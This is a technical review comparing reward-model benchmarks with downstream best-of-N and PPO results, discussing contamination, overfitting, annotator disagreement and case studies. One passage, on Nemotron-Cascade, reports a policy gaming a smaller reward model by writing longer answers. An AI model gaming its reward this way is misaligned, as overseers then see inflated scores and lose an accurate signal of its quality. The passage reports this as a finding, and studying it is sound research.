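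*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different benchmark. RMB has more than 18,000 preference pairs from 49 kinds of real-world request. GPT-4 scored the answers, and human annotators agreed with its preferences about three-quarters of the time. RMB also includes lists in which the reward model must score one good answer above several worse ones, much as in RewardBench 2.

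To check the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues had reward models pick the best of five answers to prompts from external tests of knowledge, helpfulness and safety. RMB rankings correlated positively with the results, and its lists generally predicted them better than its pairs did. The original RewardBench predicted them poorly. These findings support RewardBench 2's switch from two answers per prompt to four. The sample was small, though, because Zhou and colleagues left out language models acting as judges, and only eight of the 19 systems on their leaderboard are conventional reward models.

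They also found that an overall rank can hide a trade-off. Among the top ten systems, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57. A reward model near the top for one goal was often near the bottom for the other, so the average of the two ranks predicts neither very well.

RewardBench 2 has some predictive value for counselling conversations, which are far from its own prompts. *PRMB* (2026), a counselling benchmark, compares reward model rankings with best-of-16 results averaged over four language models. The rank correlation with those results is 0.63 for RewardBench 2 and 0.70 for PRMB's own test. The p-values are consistent with a sample of nine reward models, which is far too few to distinguish 0.63 from 0.70. The outcome measure is also crude because it scores an answer by its similarity to a counsellor's reference reply, and a good answer can look quite different.

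### PPO and the plateau

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and averaged each policy's scores on nine evaluations. The starting policy scores 54.1. A version of Tulu that its developers trained with DPO scores 60.3, which gives an idea of how much improvement to expect.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
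|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on data that includes Tulu's preference pairs | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's preference pairs | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately spoiled with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

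The first row shows a plateau. The nine reward models' scores span almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 (the paper's text gives the top of the range as 68.5 instead of 68.7), but their policies' scores span only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scores 55.6, and the reward model that scores 49.8 produced a slightly better policy than the one that scores 68.7. Below the plateau, the benchmark score does matter. The worst of the spoiled models, which scores far below random guessing, lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0.

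Part of the plateau may come from how Malik and colleagues measured the results. For each reward model, they tried several training settings and reported the best policy from any point during training. A careful developer would do the same, but this means a reward model that leads to steady improvement can get the same score as one that leads to a brief peak followed by a collapse. The starting policy may also have had only about six points to gain from these prompts, however good the reward model.

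The next table compares the two uses directly. It gives the rank correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and each kind of result, calculated from the published results for individual runs.

| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.79 | −0.04 |
| Without the three spoiled models | 0.67 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine on the plateau | 0.61 | −0.33 |

The correlation is positive in every row for best-of-16 and never positive for PPO. The −0.33 for the plateau means little because the policies being ranked are nearly tied. The −0.72 arises mainly because the three reward models with the highest benchmark scores trained some of the worst policies.

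Pearson's r across all 17 PPO runs is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 when the single worst reward model is excluded. RewardBench 2 can help a team avoid a terrible reward model, but these runs give no sign that it can find the best one for PPO.

### Reward models from another lineage

The three reward models that did best on RewardBench 2 all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. The cleanest comparison is between reward models that differ only in their starting model and share the same training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. One built on Llama scores 69.4 on RewardBench 2, and the policy trained with it scores 56.4. Two built on Tulu score about ten points lower on the benchmark (60.0 and 59.1), but their policies score higher, at 59.5 and 60.3.

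Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The mismatch they studied is surprisingly slight, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. They didn't test more distant pairings, since PPO is harder to set up when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers. The drop was smaller when the lineage matched but the reward model had trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO training.

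The Llama-based reward models judge Tulu's answers well. They gave the best results of all 17 reward models in best-of-16 sampling, where Tulu wrote every answer. They do poorly only when used for training. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the training with these reward models and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Their experiment doesn't show why the gap occurs, but theoretical work offers possible reasons.

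PPE's results don't follow the same rule. Although InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from a different model family than the Llama policy, it trained one of the best policies. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B comes from Llama 3.1, like the policy, but produced no measurable improvement. The lineage effect may be specific to PPO, or too small to detect among reward models that differ in so many other ways. Malik and colleagues tested it with only one starting policy. A stronger test would also train a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model and check whether the Llama-based ones produce better policies.

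The practical advice is to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. A team would use the recipe to train a reward model from its own language model, then use that reward model for PPO.

### More recent training runs

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that RewardBench scores tracked the quality of reward models overall, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better policy. It compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, each used to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with the largest reward model did best on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests, even after style control. It also scored about 3% higher on competition mathematics than the policy trained with the smallest, while programming scores hardly changed.

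The training curves suggest one reason. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. A fixed set of answers can't fully test for this weakness, because the long answers that exploit the reward model don't exist until the policy learns to write them.

However, a reward model's size isn't a reliable substitute for a benchmark. In PPE's experiment, the reward model with 340 billion parameters trained the lowest-rated policy, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model did much better than its 20-billion-parameter one. A single team built the reward models in *Nemotron-Cascade* to study size, whereas PPE's came from many developers who used different data and methods.

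*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before judging an answer. The two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, perform about equally well on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes. *R-Align* then used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

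The paper treats this as evidence that existing benchmarks cannot predict training results. One pair of reward models is too little to support such a general claim, though it does show that similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similar outcomes. Lineage could also have contributed, since the successful reward model belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the policy. Both runs seemed to be going well when judged by reward alone. The timing of the evaluation also matters, because keeping only the best early version of each policy, as Malik and colleagues did, might have hidden much of the difference.

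A more specialized benchmark does not necessarily predict downstream performance well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users, and compares its ranking with results from both best-of-N sampling and PPO. Its rank correlations are 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, against at most 0.14 for two earlier personalized tests. On a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, it scores 0.92 and 0.93. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the earlier tests score about 0.66 to 0.70 on the same measure with rank correlations close to zero. The published correlations are consistent with a comparison of six reward models. With so few, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.37 or higher about one time in four.

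## Do the alternatives to benchmark accuracy agree with one another?

If static benchmark accuracy simply ranked reward models in the wrong order, the alternatives should agree on a better one. PMDC and PPE have three reward models in common and together provide four measures of each.

| Measure | What it captures | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
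| PMDC agreement rate | How often it wins the most extreme disputes | 91.6% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| PPE, Spearman's rho | How well it orders 20 language models | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| PPE, vote accuracy | How often it matches an individual voter | 56.6% | 60.6% | 62.4% |
| PPE, Arena Score | How good a policy it trains | 1173 | 1189 | 1176 |

PMDC and Spearman's rho both rank the Skywork Gemma model first, ArmoRM second and the Skywork Llama model last. Vote accuracy reverses this order, although it is computed from the same votes as Spearman's rho. Arena Scores put ArmoRM first, but its 13-point lead over the Skywork Llama model is close to the margin of error, and the two Skywork models are within the margin of error of each other.

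All four results could be correct, because each measure tests a different ability. A reward model can win nearly all of PMDC's extreme disagreements and still be mediocre on ordinary pairs. Errors that lower its vote accuracy can cancel out when it ranks language models. Training with DPO depends instead on how the reward model ranks several answers from the same language model.

Three models illustrate this but can't prove it. They have only six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would be identical or exactly reversed one time in three. ArmoRM and the Skywork Llama model are also nearly tied on PMDC and on Spearman's rho. If a software fault lowered the Skywork Gemma model's vote accuracy, the 60.3% that Liu and colleagues measured later would put it level with ArmoRM. The contrast between the two Skywork models is more reliable, because the Gemma model wins easily on PMDC while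 the Llama model still leads by two points on individual votes.

Frick and colleagues also report results for seven subsets of the votes, such as mathematics prompts and pairs of similar answers. The Skywork Gemma model has the lowest accuracy of the three in every subset. The order by Spearman's rho changes much more across subsets. It matches PMDC's order in only three of the seven, and the Gemma model has the lowest rho on programming, mathematics and similar answers. Smaller subsets make rho noisier, but the agreement between PMDC and Spearman's rho may still depend on PPE's mix of prompts.

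### Larger comparisons

In one larger comparison, different tests agreed closely. Malik and colleagues scored the 17 reward models from their PPO experiments on five evaluations, which were both versions of RewardBench, both halves of PPE, and RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model's scores reflect subtle errors and not style. The Pearson correlations between the evaluations range from 0.89 to 0.98, with the lowest between RewardBench 2 and the human-vote half of PPE.

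However, the 17 include the three deliberately spoiled reward models, whose very low scores raise the correlations. Among Liu and colleagues' 24 older models, the rank correlation between RewardBench 2 and the human votes was only 0.15. The tests seem to agree on which reward models are bad but not on how to rank the reasonably good ones.

Rankings of language models used as judges also vary between benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked such models by their chance-corrected agreement with the labels on three benchmarks, including the original RewardBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on all three benchmarks.

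Reward models differ even on one-word answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had them score possible answers to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" It compared the results with a ranking from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. Kendall's tau averaged 0.29, so a typical reward model ordered about 65% of the pairs of items as people did. Some of this difference was to be expected, because the website's users saw pictures and could answer by personal taste. But the reward models' rankings also differed substantially from one another.

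### When people disagree about the better answer

PMDC and PPE's vote accuracy both treat one answer in each pair as the better one, but people often disagree about which one that is. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs judged by four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs judged by three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred opposite answers, unless all of their preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

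The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why. The table shows the most common causes, and a pair can have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Factual errors or defective text | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
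| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |

Assigning causes to the disagreements takes some judgment, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same examples. Still, errors account for a minority of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues estimate that more than 75% involve individual preferences or different readings of the request, and these would remain even with more careful annotators.

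A reward model could reflect such a disagreement by giving the two answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a Bradley–Terry reward model on the majority labels in MultiPref and converting its score gaps into probabilities that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring answer. These probabilities averaged 79% on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, 80% on diverging pairs, and 82% on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label lowered the averages to 67%, 66% and 69%, so the reward model became less confident overall but still didn't separate diverging pairs from the rest.

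Two publicly available reward models did no better. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen divisive pair of answers had a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Skywork's Gemma model got 49% and a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model got 40%, compared with 50% for guessing, so Nemotron tended to score the answers further apart when people disagreed. A reward model trained to predict the spread of annotators' opinions as well as their average reached 62%, with no loss of accuracy. Most reward models don't predict this spread, so a wide gap between their scores is not evidence that people agree.

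The same experiment gives another reason to doubt the Skywork Gemma model's PPE result. The model matched 65% of the individual labels in MultiPref, about one percentage point below the best reward model in the comparison, which had been trained on MultiPref. The figures aren't directly comparable with PPE's because the annotators and answers differ, but a model that does this well on MultiPref would be expected to match more than 56.6% of PPE's votes.

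### Three researchers and thousands of voters

PMDC and PPE also treat human disagreement differently. When Luo and colleagues checked their oracle against the majority vote of three researchers, they counted a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous vote. PPE has thousands of voters but only one vote per pair.

This alone can change a score. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A majority of three people chosen at random will prefer A with a probability of

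0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

On pairs where 70% of people prefer one answer, a reward model that always chose the more popular answer would agree with 70% of single votes and 78% of three-person majorities, even though its choices would be the same in both cases.

The actual difference is much larger. Claude Sonnet 4, PMDC's oracle, agreed with the researchers' majority on 94.5% of the pairs. If each researcher judged independently and was equally likely to agree with Claude on every pair, that figure would mean each agreed with it about 86% of the time. The best group of language model judges in the original PPE table matches 68.59% of the votes. PMDC's extreme pairs are therefore probably less divisive than typical pairs from Chatbot Arena, though a wide score gap doesn't guarantee this.

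The researchers may also agree with one another more than ordinary users would. Three people in the same profession could share a preference for thorough, well-organized answers, and a majority vote would keep that preference while removing individual quirks. Arena users have more varied tastes and purposes. A reward model could therefore rank lower with one group than with the other without making more mistakes.

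### Tests in which the best answer depends on the request

A user's preference can also be part of the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models recognize such preferences. Language models first write four answers to an ordinary prompt, which differ in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. Another language model call then writes a new prompt for each answer, describing a situation in which that answer is the most suitable. In one example, all four answers define armed robbery. A short, formal definition suits someone preparing legal documents, and a long, casual explanation suits someone running a safety workshop for teenagers.

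Each new prompt has two paraphrases, which brings the total to 12 prompts for every four answers. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Language models checked the material for quality, and people inspected a random 20% of the sets.

In RMGAP, each of the four answers is correct for its own prompts and wrong for the others, unlike in a benchmark where one answer is better for everyone. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four answers in the same order would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the correct answer 25% of the time. To do better, it would have to take the prompt into account.

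Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations, some of which use the same language model with different scoring methods. They report pairwise accuracy, best-of-N accuracy (how often the correct answer scores highest of the four) and consistency. A set of paraphrases counts as consistent only if all three versions of the prompt produce the same ranking of all four answers. The table shows seven of the configurations. In listwise scoring, a language model writes out a ranking of the four answers. In pointwise scoring, it gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10. The verifier scores an answer by how likely the language model is to say "yes" when asked whether the answer is good.

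| | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, listwise | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, listwise | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 39.3% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, pointwise | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, pointwise | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

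Pairwise and best-of-N accuracy rank the 24 configurations in almost the same order. The only differences are four swaps between neighbours, and the rank correlation is above 0.99. Ranking by consistency changes the order much more. For the seven configurations in the table, the rank correlation between consistency and pairwise accuracy is −0.25. Qwen3-235B with listwise scoring, for example, is close to the top on accuracy but keeps the same ranking across paraphrases only 16% of the time.

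Consistency alone isn't a good reason to choose a reward model, since one that ignored the prompt would score 100%. Two language models trained with DPO have a pairwise accuracy of only about 55%, yet their consistency, between 55 and 59%, is higher than that of three of the five conventional reward models in Zhou and Li's main comparison. The measure is also very strict. If a paraphrase makes two wrong answers swap places in the ranking, the whole set counts as inconsistent, although the swap wouldn't affect a best-of-N choice.

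PMDC also evaluated four of the reward models in RMGAP. The two Skywork V2 models fall in PMDC's ranking but not in RMGAP's. RMGAP ranks them above URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B and the original Skywork Llama model, while PMDC ranks them below both. Across the four models, RMGAP's rank correlation is −0.6 with PMDC and 0.8 with RewardBench 2. Four models are too few to support a firm conclusion, especially as Skywork built three of them.

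Zhou and Li acknowledge that rankings might change if people wrote the prompts and answers. They also didn't train policies, so it is unknown whether a high RMGAP score predicts better training results.

### Preferences that the prompt doesn't state

*Personalized RewardBench* covers a harder case, in which the user's preferences don't appear in the question. Its 2,830 questions come from a dataset that also records what each user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that meets those preferences and another that avoids meeting them.

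Two conventional reward models appear in both RMGAP and *Personalized RewardBench*, and they rank in the opposite order on each. On RMGAP, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has a pairwise accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 61.9% for InternLM2-7B-Reward. On *Personalized RewardBench*, InternLM2-7B-Reward leads in two of the three subject areas. Its average, weighted by the number of questions, is 71.4%, compared with 68.8% for the Skywork model.

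The two tests measure different abilities. In the main results of *Personalized RewardBench*, the reward models are given the question and the answers but nothing about the user. They can therefore beat guessing only to the extent that the user's wishes overlap with general ideas of a good answer, and the paper attributes their scores to this overlap. Human raters also found the preferred answers somewhat better in general, with average helpfulness scores of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, against 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. A reward model that judges general quality well could therefore score well without any ability to personalize.

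Adding the user's raw history to the input made standard reward models less accurate, probably because their training data included no such material. The paper also fine-tuned five kinds of reward model designed for personalization, but InternLM2-7B-Reward beat all of them in every subject area. However, the comparison puts some of these methods at a disadvantage, because they learn a person's tastes from several questions and the benchmark has only one per user.

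## Do the test cases, the judge or overfitting explain the reordering?

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B moves the most between the two rankings, falling from first place on RewardBench 2 to last place in PMDC. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that static benchmarks overrate the model, but PMDC's test cases or its judge could also explain the fall.

Comparing the V2 model with its predecessor, the original Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, narrows the possible explanations, because both were trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

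| | Original Skywork Llama | V2 Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 82,000 | 26 million |
| RewardBench | 92.5 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 62.1% | 77.3% |
| PMDC agreement rate | 44.1% | 24.9% |

Scale and architecture can't explain the gap in this table, since the two models share both. Luo and colleagues suggest that these factors matter, because the top two models in PMDC both have 27 billion parameters and are built on Gemma 2. The training settings of the two models in the table differ somewhat, but the obvious difference is the data. Training on the V2 data may have raised the model's benchmark scores without making it better at judging answers, or left it with odd preferences on unfamiliar answers. It may also have given the model preferences that differ from those of PMDC's judge.

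### Leaked prompts and tuning to the test

A reward model can overfit to a benchmark because its training data contain the test prompts, because its developers keep whichever version scores best, or because they train on pairs built the same way as the benchmark's. There is some evidence of all three for the original RewardBench.

In 2024, the RewardBench team warned Skywork that its training data overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. Most of the affected prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a collection in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct wrote both the questions and the answers. The RewardBench team suspects that Llama had seen the test prompts in its own training and reproduced them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, counted matching runs of seven or more words in their own data and in two other widely used training sets.

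| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork 80K, original version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

The leak does not seem to have raised the models' scores. When the Skywork team retrained both of its reward models on the cleaned data, the Llama model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the Gemma model's from 93.8 to 94.3. A likely reason is that the original training data included the benchmark's questions but not its answers or labels. Llama wrote new answers to the questions, and ArmoRM scored those answers.

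Choosing model versions by their test score is harder to rule out as an explanation. In their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions on RewardBench itself, where the Bradley–Terry loss came first with 93.8 and a close variant scored 93.7. After releasing their models, they filtered the training data again and reached 96.8. They didn't release that version, partly because they couldn't tell whether the higher score came from overfitting or from a better reward model.

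Training data can also resemble a test without sharing any prompts. The original Skywork data include 8,504 pairs in which the rejected answer looks well written but contains a specific error. In RewardBench 2's Focus domain, the rejected answers are similarly competent but address a slightly different question. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different data, and the one trained on Skywork's pairs scored 92.3 on Focus, compared with 76.2 for one trained on Tulu's. The V2 models were developed from the cleaned Skywork data, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama version scores 98.4. Spotting answers that miss the question is a real skill, but models trained on such pairs probably do it better on RewardBench 2 than they would on other material.

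### Why overfitting is a poor fit for the V2 models

Overfitting to RewardBench probably doesn't explain the reordering, because the older models should then have fallen too. Their developers mainly targeted that benchmark, and QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B score 94.4 and 93.8 on it, yet these two models lead PMDC. The five older models with known scores rank in the same order on both versions of RewardBench, and PMDC largely preserves that order.

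The timing also counts against overfitting to RewardBench 2. Liu and colleagues (2025) describe experiments on an early version of the V2 data, which had 16 million pairs and predated RewardBench 2. A model trained on only 290,000 of those pairs already beat the best earlier open reward model on the average of six other benchmarks. The final 8-billion-parameter Llama model leads the older open reward models on all seven benchmarks, including PPE's human votes, which would be unlikely if it had only adapted to one test.

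The V2 team also checked for leaks more strictly than before. They first filtered for long matches with benchmark prompts, then searched both prompts and answers for matches as short as five words or word fragments. A language model sorted the new matches and found only common phrases. The team did all this checking themselves, and they tracked the six-benchmark average while building the data, so some tuning to benchmarks in general remains possible.

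Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlate less closely for outside developers' models than for the models they trained themselves. They see this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that the outside developers had tuned their models to version 1. But the outside models were the top of the leaderboard, so their scores fell within a narrow range, which lowers a correlation even without tuning.

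The 24 older reward models that Liu and colleagues tested show roughly how large this effect is. The Pearson correlation between scores on the two versions is 0.87 across all 24 models, but only 0.55 among the eleven that score above 92 on the original RewardBench. A fair test for metric capture would compare outside and in-house models with the same spread of scores.

A direct test of overfitting would need new items, which a team could build by applying RewardBench 2's method to unpublished prompts. The team could then score the same models again. If the V2 lead disappeared, Luo and colleagues would have evidence of overfitting. If the lead held, overfitting to the existing items could not explain the PMDC result.

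### Similar averages, different mistakes

Reward models can have similar accuracy and still disagree on unfamiliar answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the same preference pairs and varied only the random seeds. The models performed about equally well on familiar data but gave quite different scores to the answers of a policy that had moved away from that data. The scores differed more when the seeds varied during pretraining, when a language model first learns from raw text. The training pairs are consistent with many ways of scoring unusual answers, and the random seed affects which one a model learns.

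Differences in training data have a larger effect. Two of Malik and colleagues' reward models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and are only 1.1 points apart on RewardBench 2.

| | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Tulu's pairs | 69.4 | 75.4 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 69.1 |
| Trained on Skywork's pairs | 70.5 | 62.5 | 38.1 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 71.1 |

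Exactly one of the two models must be right on at least 13% of the Factuality prompts and at least 16% of the Focus prompts. A disagreement-based test that drew mostly on factual questions would probably favour the first model, and one that drew on questions with tempting but slightly wrong answers would favour the second. Neither result would mean the benchmark average was wrong.

Even the wording of a question can affect a reward model's accuracy. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered existing benchmark items in ways that shouldn't change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them. Strong reward models lost a lot of accuracy, and some did worse than guessing. PMDC also rewrites its prompts, so some of its disagreements may come from this fragility. But *reWordBench* appeared before the V2 models, and fragility would explain their fall only if they were more fragile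 than the older models.

Comparing PMDC's ranking with each RewardBench 2 domain separately can show which skills the two tests share. The correlations below cover the eight models in the earlier comparison, without the DeBERTa model. The last two columns compare PMDC's judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with the model it ranks last.

| RewardBench 2 domain | Rank correlation with PMDC | Claude Sonnet 4 | V2 Llama 8B |
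|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 0.48 | 79.4 | 81.2 |
| Safety | −0.07 | 89.1 | 96.7 |
| Math | −0.26 | 70.5 | 77.6 |
| Factuality | −0.48 | 76.1 | 84.6 |
| Focus | −0.57 | 76.0 | 98.4 |
| Precise instruction following | −0.88 | 35.9 | 66.2 |

PMDC ranks reward models in nearly the reverse of their order for precise instruction following. In that domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same language model, so their general quality is similar and the main difference is whether they obey the constraint. Recognizing the more insightful or better-organized answer therefore doesn't improve a reward model's score. By contrast, both answers in PMDC's published pairs usually do what the user asked and differ in depth, tone or layout.

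Eight models are too few to conclude much from any one correlation, and the most extreme of six correlations will tend to look striking. The V2 models account for much of the −0.88 correlation. Among the five older models the correlation is −0.6, but their scores on this domain range only from 37 to 45, and each score has a standard error of about four points.

Claude's scores fit the same pattern. By RewardBench 2's labels, it is less accurate than the V2 Llama model in every domain, and in Focus and precise instruction following it scores below all eight reward models. These scores come from the better of two prompting methods that Malik and colleagues tried. A team that trusts RewardBench 2's labels therefore has little reason to trust Claude over the V2 model when the two disagree about a strict instruction. Claude could still be a good judge of PMDC's pairs, which call for different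 skills.

Running PMDC's selection formula on RewardBench 2's own answers would separate the effect of the cases from the effect of the judge, and it would need no new labels. Outside the Ties domain, RewardBench 2 has about 5,300 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. If the V2 models also lost the ten most extreme disagreements per match in this pool, their low PMDC rank would be due to large errors that an average hides. If they won, it would have to be due to PMDC's prompts, answers or judge.

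### The five published cases

Luo and colleagues print five of PMDC's pairs in full. A Skywork V2 model loses in all five. In the table, a number is positive if the reward model scored the judge's choice higher and negative if it scored the other answer higher.

| Question | V2 model | Gap | Opponent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A lemming jumps off a cliff | V2 Llama 8B | −0.588 | ArmoRM | +0.149 |
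| 2. A poem for Women's Day | V2 Llama 8B | −0.428 | Original Skywork Llama | +0.192 |
| 3. How to stop an aggressive cat | V2 Llama 8B | −0.533 | QRM Gemma | +0.066 |
| 4. AI in healthcare | V2 Qwen3 8B | −0.540 | Skywork Gemma | +0.290 |
| 5. Light from hot metals | V2 Llama 3B | −0.097 | ArmoRM | +0.673 |

Luo and colleagues diagnose a bias in the V2 model in each case. They attribute cases 1, 4 and 5 to a preference for short answers where the question needed a detailed one, and also describe insensitivity to literary quality and context. But the answers can often be interpreted differently.

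In case 2, the user wants a funny, interesting and inspiring poem. The judge chose a free-verse poem that ends two lines of one stanza with the word "attitude". The V2 model chose a rhymed poem that jokes about the contents of a handbag. Luo and colleagues call it beautifully crafted but less bold. Many readers would prefer the rhymed poem, and length has little to do with the choice.

Case 3 is a multiple-choice question about which advice should come next. Both answers choose option D for much the same reasons. The judge preferred the one with the clearer layout, and the commentary praises its checkmark emoji. In the caption, Luo and colleagues say the V2 model is biased against "comprehensive analytical responses", but the answer V2 preferred is the one they label "Comprehensive Analysis".

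The printed scores also contradict the headings in cases 3 and 4. In case 3, for example, the headings list QRM as preferring answer A and Skywork as preferring answer B, but each model scored the other answer higher. If the headings were right, the V2 models would have won both pairs. The surrounding discussion mostly agrees with the scores, so the headings are probably wrong, but the error makes these cases weaker evidence.

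In case 4, the user asks for a scenario in which AI improves healthcare. The V2 model preferred an answer about one hospital's heart department. The judge preferred one that also covers administrative work and lists challenges such as data privacy. The wider coverage helps if the user wants an overview, but one department may be enough for a scenario.

The V2 model's preference in case 5 is slight and easy to defend. The question asks which wavelengths hot metals emit at different temperatures. The model preferred an answer that gives the peak wavelength at six temperatures. The judge preferred one that explains the physics more accessibly and includes a table of temperatures and colours, along with a law about brightness that the user didn't ask about. The judge's choice also begins by calling the question excellent, and the winning answer in case 1 opens with similar praise.

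Five hand-picked pairs are weak evidence of how often any of this happens. At the V2 models' overall agreement rates, five random pairs with these models would all be losses about one time in five. Still, the cases make it doubtful that the V2 models lose mainly because they miss errors, since neither the judge nor the commentary gives a clear factual mistake as the reason for rejecting any of their choices.

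### Which side has the bias?

Perhaps the judge favors long, elaborate answers and the V2 models do not. RM-Bench can test the second half of this idea. It takes pairs in which one answer contains a small error and varies how elaborate each answer is. In easy pairs, the correct answer is more elaborate. In normal pairs, the two answers match in style. In hard pairs, the incorrect answer is more elaborate, so a reward model that relies on style will choose it. Liu and colleagues report results on all three kinds of pairs for six of PMDC's models, though they use the later v0.2 versions of the two original Skywork models.

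| | PMDC rank | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B, v0.2 | 1 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| ArmoRM | 5 | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| Original Skywork Llama, v0.2 | 6 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 7 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| V2 Llama 3B | 9 | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 10 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

PMDC's top-ranked model chose the right answer in 42% of the hard pairs, compared with 86.5% for its bottom-ranked model. The rank correlation between PMDC and the hard pairs is −0.89, but three of the six models are V2 models, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between families. The v0.2 versions add some uncertainty too, because the v0.2 Llama model averages seven points lower on RM-Bench than the previous version.

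These results are also evidence against a simple preference for short or plain answers in the V2 models. Such a preference would lower their accuracy on the easy pairs, where the V2 Llama 8B model scores 97%. PPE's human votes are further evidence against it. Voters chose the longer answer about 60% of the time, and the model agreed with 77.3% of all votes. Even if the model disagreed only when voters chose the longer answer, it would still have agreed with more than 60% of those votes.

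However, RM-Bench doesn't cover the situation in PMDC's published pairs. In RM-Bench, one answer is wrong and style is a distraction. When both answers are correct, style and depth may be legitimate reasons to prefer one. A reward model that has learned to ignore presentation that hides an error may still undervalue good presentation when the answers don't differ in any other way.

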